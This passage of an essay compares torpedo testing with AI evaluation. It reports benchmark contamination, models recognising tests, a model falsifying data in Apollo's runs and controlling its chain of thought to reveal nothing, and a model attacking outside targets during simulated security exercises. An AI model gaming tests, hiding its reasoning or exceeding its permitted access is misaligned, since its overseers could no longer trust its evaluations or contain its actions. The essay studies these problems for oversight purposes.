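In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working repair failed if it used a different name. In another case, the tests covered three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one of them.

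The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark. The Decoder reported that 59.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that is the share of the audited problems, and the audit covered only problems the model had trouble with. If all the flawed problems were unsolvable, a model could score at most 83.6 per cent without cheating, and the best models had already reached 80.9.

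Models could do better than that by reproducing answers from their training data. The problems and their solutions were public, and OpenAI found that leading models from three companies had been trained on some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one official repair when given only the task's ID. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes.

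Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. The improvement may have come from better programming or from better memory of the answers, and the benchmark could no longer show which.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to retire a benchmark that made its rivals look good. The motive matters little to the findings, because the individual flaws are public and can be checked. A more important limit is that the audit examined problems the model often failed. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but a poor way to find tests that accept faulty work, as the Mark 14's tests did.

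A human expert's answer can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. They did not use a model as judge because it would add another source of error. When an answer was a formula, they supplied values for the symbols and asked for a number that a program could compare with the expert's.

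OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts who had set the problems, the experts found and corrected subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each wrong answer in the key would have lowered its score by two percentage points.

Newport discounted its net firings when they contradicted the depth recorder. Chandra and colleagues instead checked both the model's answer and the expert's when the two disagreed. But this procedure finds an error only when there is a disagreement. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so a model and an answer key could in principle contain the same mistake. The answers were hard to guess, so an accidental match is unlikely, but the model and the expert could still have used the same wrong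 method.

### Tests unlike real use

Many benchmarks differ from real work because their tasks are easier to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. In a later test by Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own tasks, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

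Torpedo test conditions could also be misleading, as the light exercise heads were, but the torpedo did not recognize that it was being tested and change its behavior. AI testers can closely copy the conditions of real use and still get a misleading result if the model detects a remaining difference and responds to it. AI testing is therefore harder than the torpedo cases suggest.

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside its assigned task. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move based on knowledge the player's character would not have.

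Testers usually look for test awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's safety report on one model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI systems. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent when it had the largest allowance for reasoning. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend, because its test awareness was high and the time for testing was short.

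How much awareness can hide depends on how often the model recognises a test without writing that it has. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in a share *a* of the runs because it recognises the test, and misbehaves at a rate *p* in the others. Testers then observe a rate of

(1 − a) × p

If *a* is 50.6 per cent and the observed rate is 0.17 per cent, then *p* is 0.34 per cent, still far below Sol's 36 per cent. But if the model recognised the test in 99 per cent of runs, *p* would be 17 per cent. This is a rough illustration, because Apollo's awareness figure does not come from this one test, and a model may be most likely to recognise a test in the runs where it would otherwise misbehave.

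It is reasonable to worry that Astra recognises tests without saying so, because it has unusual control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. In one example, when told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra can therefore produce reasoning that reveals nothing about how it reached an answer, but this does not show that it hid its awareness of being tested in Apollo's tests, where nobody had asked it to.

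OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the next version, released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical review that quotes the card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that developers are losing ground, which is plausible. He also expects future Astra models always to detect when they are being tested, but that conclusion is premature. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that awareness in Apollo's tests fell from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it has not risen with every release.

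These percentages are hard to compare across reports. The Astra card gives 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, well below Forkast's figure, presumably because the model version or the set of tests differed.

A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, if it treats everything as simulated and so treats harmful actions as harmless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

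Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, which it was. The institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation while it broke into real systems, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation gives little reassurance that it would act differently in a real environment.

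One response is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation, and had Astra produce the next turn. Another model imitated the responses of the computer tools, so the tests could not damage real systems. A monitoring model then rated the results and flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

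To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Astra may have detected clues that Sol missed, or may simply mention the possibility of a test more often. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This supports the comparison between the two models, although the exclusion would miss runs in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

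### Where AI testing is better

A live Mark 14 torpedo cost about $10,000, and firing it destroyed it. Astra's attempt at all 50 physics problems cost $116, so the price of one torpedo would have paid for about 86 such attempts. Chandra and colleagues ran the set only once per model to save time and money, which leaves some uncertainty. If the 50 problems were a random sample of a larger set, a score of 49 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89 per cent.

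Tests that are quick and easy to repeat are most useful for finding rare failures. Besides the 10,000 runs already mentioned, Apollo made 20,000 in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. Astra falsified no data in any of them. Zero failures in 20,000 independent runs would normally mean that the true rate under those conditions is below about one in 6,700. Apollo's whole testing period lasted three days, while Bell's engineers took about six months to make 192 runs with the Mark 24.

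Copies of a model are also identical, whereas torpedoes differed in workmanship and could change during weeks at sea. A tester can restart a model from the same point and alter one sentence, as AISI did with the rule about internet access. Newport could never repeat a shot in the same waves with the torpedo in exactly the same condition.

Outsiders can often repeat the tests too. Chandra and colleagues published their problems and test configuration, so anyone with access to a model can check the result. Newport's monopoly left captains with no comparable way to check its tests. However, published problems can end up in the next model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommends privately written problems for this reason, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

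Outside testers do not always get to examine the system that the public will use. AISI found a way round the safeguards of GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not verify the final version. Apollo likewise tested a near-final version of Astra. The developer designs the model, runs most of the tests and decides when to release it. This is close to Newport's position, except that the developer now publishes outsiders' criticism in its own safety reports.

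### How the Pentagon accepts a weapon

American weapons must go through a more formal testing system. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to be the only judges of their own weapons. The services still carry out the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, assesses the results independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

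US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. A computer simulation alone does not count. Employees of the manufacturer may not take part unless they would also support the weapon in combat. A major programme cannot go beyond limited early production until the Pentagon's director of operational testing has reported on it. The Pentagon can still buy the weapon if the report is bad.

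These rules would have excluded much of what Newport did before the war. They also suit an AI-guided weapon better than a benchmark does, because they require testing the machine and its crew together. Nobody had tested whether the Patriot's crews could catch the system's errors.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, calls for realistic tests showing that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. For a weapon like the T5, that would have meant testing it against a noisemaker. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Testers must check the weapon again after software changes, including those that come from machine learning.

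The directive does not specify how many decoys to try or what error rate is acceptable. Testers can only use countermeasures they have thought of, and an enemy has good reason to look for others. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review that new autonomous weapons normally need.

On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He called some of its work redundant and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. About half as many people now had to carry out the same legal duties.

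The pressure for speed increased in January 2026, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy that listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove and called for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Much of this software is for office work or analysis and is not part of any weapon. But a model that helps choose targets can contribute to a misidentification even if it doesn't steer a weapon.

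In 2023, before the cuts, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. The services could therefore buy similar systems under different rules. The finding concerned purchasing in general and does not show that any particular weapon was badly tested.

### Speed and independence

There are serious arguments for getting weapons into use faster. A weapon protects nobody while it is still being tested. Software and countermeasures can change within weeks, so the results of a two-year test may be out of date by the time it ends. Some faults also appear only in service, as the pressure leak in German torpedoes did.

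But learning from use works only if somebody believes the reports, as submarine captains who fired the Mark 14 torpedo found. Relying on field reports is even riskier when the fault is misidentification. A captain whose torpedo failed to explode usually survived to report it, but a weapon that confuses friendly aircraft with missiles may kill a pilot before anyone knows about the fault.

Independent testing can also be quick. Lockwood's first net firings took two days. An AI-guided weapon would need such tests repeatedly, because each new version of its software may recognise targets differently. A test office with half its former staff will find it harder to keep up.
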